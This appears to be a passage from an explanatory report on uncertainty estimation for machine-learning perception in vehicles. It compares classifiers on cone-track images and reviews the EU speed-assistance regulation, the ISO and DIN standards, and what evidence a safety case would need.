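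*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues, 2025) describes a driverless racing car that follows tracks marked by coloured cones. A classifier uses a camera picture to predict whether the track ahead is straight or bends left or right, with three degrees of sharpness on each side. The car's controller then lowers the requested speed if the prediction is uncertain. The study compared three networks on 184 test pictures.

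| Network | Seven classes | Correct of 184 | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CNN | 67.9% | 125 | 81.1% |
| Bayesian neural network | 56.5% | 104 | 82.6% |
| Set-based network | 75.5% | 139 | 87.5% |

The set-based network can assign probability to a group of classes without dividing it among them. For a speed limit, it might put 0.5 on {30}, 0.2 on {80} and 0.3 on {30, 80}. The 0.3 is support for the sign being one of the two, with no grounds for preferring either. To get ordinary probabilities, the system splits the 0.3 equally, which gives 0.65 for 30 and 0.35 for 80. Unlike the sets from conformal prediction, these sets have no guaranteed rate of containing the right answer.

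This suits the cone pictures well. A bend of 34 degrees counts as easy and one of 36 degrees as medium, so many of the errors are between neighbouring classes that look almost the same. When the researchers merged the degrees of sharpness into plain left and right, the Bayesian neural network moved slightly ahead of the ordinary one. They suspect the Bayesian network was too cautious with so little data, as only 588 pictures, about 84 per class, remained for fitting the weights.

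The network's uncertainty also has to rise when the track is unclear. On 268 pictures with fallen cones, random cones or confusing junctions, the set-based network's entropy rose clearly above its usual level. The Bayesian neural network already gave moderate uncertainty for many ordinary pictures, which would slow the car unnecessarily.

This result doesn't settle whether Bayesian methods work in general, because the study tested only the Laplace Bridge and not Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble. The set-based network beat the ordinary CNN by 14 pictures, which could be partly luck. GTSRB is far larger, and its classes are sharply defined, since no sign is partly a 30 and partly an 80. Still, the result shows that being Bayesian is not enough to make a network more accurate or more useful to a controller.

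### What do the rules require?

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements for ISA. The system must recognise every numerical speed limit sign that applies to the vehicle and determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 56 metres in that time. The requirement applies at least to signs of standard design, size and position with no significant damage. This minimum does not cover faded, bent or vandalised signs, for which a good uncertainty estimate would be most valuable.

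The manufacturer can choose whether the system gets the speed limit from the camera, signals from roadside equipment, map data or a combination. A sign counts as applicable if it covers at least one lane of the carriageway, so this definition doesn't determine which limit to show when lanes have different limits.

Two provisions indirectly address uncertainty. A warning light must come on if a failure, such as a blocked sensor, prevents the system from meeting the requirements, although temporary causes such as sun glare are exempt. In circumstances that the regulation lists, the system must also indicate to the driver that no speed limit is available. It may still display an assumed limit, but only with a question mark beside the number.

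The regulation requires a question mark when the speed limit is missing, although the symbol would also be a natural way to show a doubtful reading. The requirements for warnings, display and sign recognition don't oblige the system to calculate a confidence, and a car that displays a wrong limit with a softmax score of 0.4 needs no question mark. The regulation is also written for a human driver. Manufacturers may switch intelligent speed assistance (ISA) off while an automated system controls the speed, so these rules can't serve as the standard for a vehicle that reads signs for itself.

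Two ISO documents cover vehicle safety more broadly. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the intended function is inadequate. A typical case is a working camera and classifier misreading a dark sign. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Their scopes alone don't settle whether a sign recognition system must estimate its uncertainty.

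DIN SPEC 92005, published as DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and available free in English, is the specification that addresses uncertainty quantification by name. It gives guidance and requirements for developing and using methods that quantify uncertainty in machine learning. It also defines the basic terms and surveys the available methods and their characteristics, according to AI Standards Hub's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute whose staff developed the uncertainty wrapper, helped to write it and provided the deputy chair, as Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* notes. The document applies to machine learning in general. A carmaker can follow it voluntarily or agree to it in a contract with a supplier, but it doesn't by itself create a legal duty to estimate uncertainty.

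### Evidence for a safety case

A manufacturer that wants to rely on an uncertainty estimate would have to justify it in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The manufacturer would first need a count of errors by cause. The MG would display about 257 wrong limits per 1,000 changes. If the classifier caused a fifth of them, or 51, and a supervisor caught 88% of those, as the softmax score did at the stricter setting in Weiss and Tonella's test, that would remove 45 errors and leave 212. If the classifier caused nearly all the errors, the same supervisor would leave only about 31. The reported results of Thatcham's test don't break down errors by cause, so nobody outside the companies can tell which case is closer to the truth.

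The system must also be tested over enough miles. If the limit changes once per mile and the system makes no errors, the 250 miles of the EU test would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1.2%, by the same calculation as for uncertainty wrappers. Euro NCAP is introducing drives of about 1,200 miles in at least three countries, which would lower the bound to 0.25% under the same assumptions. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 miles without an error, and repeated drives on the same roads would add less evidence than drives on new ones.

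Refused readings should also be counted, because they too could lead drivers to switch ISA off. Thatcham warns that drivers will do this if they see too many wrong limits, and a display that often shows a question mark instead of a limit could have the same effect. There should be data on this, because the EU regulation requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with the system on and how often drivers override the limit it has found.

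All of these measurements have to use the software that runs in the car. Rounding weights to 4 bits or replacing 20 passes with one changes the uncertainty values, so a threshold chosen on the original network may reject too many readings or too few. Updates after the car is sold cause the same problem. A spokesperson for the Flemish transport ministry, which approved Tesla's system in Belgium, described it to Reuters as "a learning system" that adapts over time. An error bound applies to only one version of the weights, so the manufacturer would have to recalculate it after each update, using signs that were not in the new version's training data.
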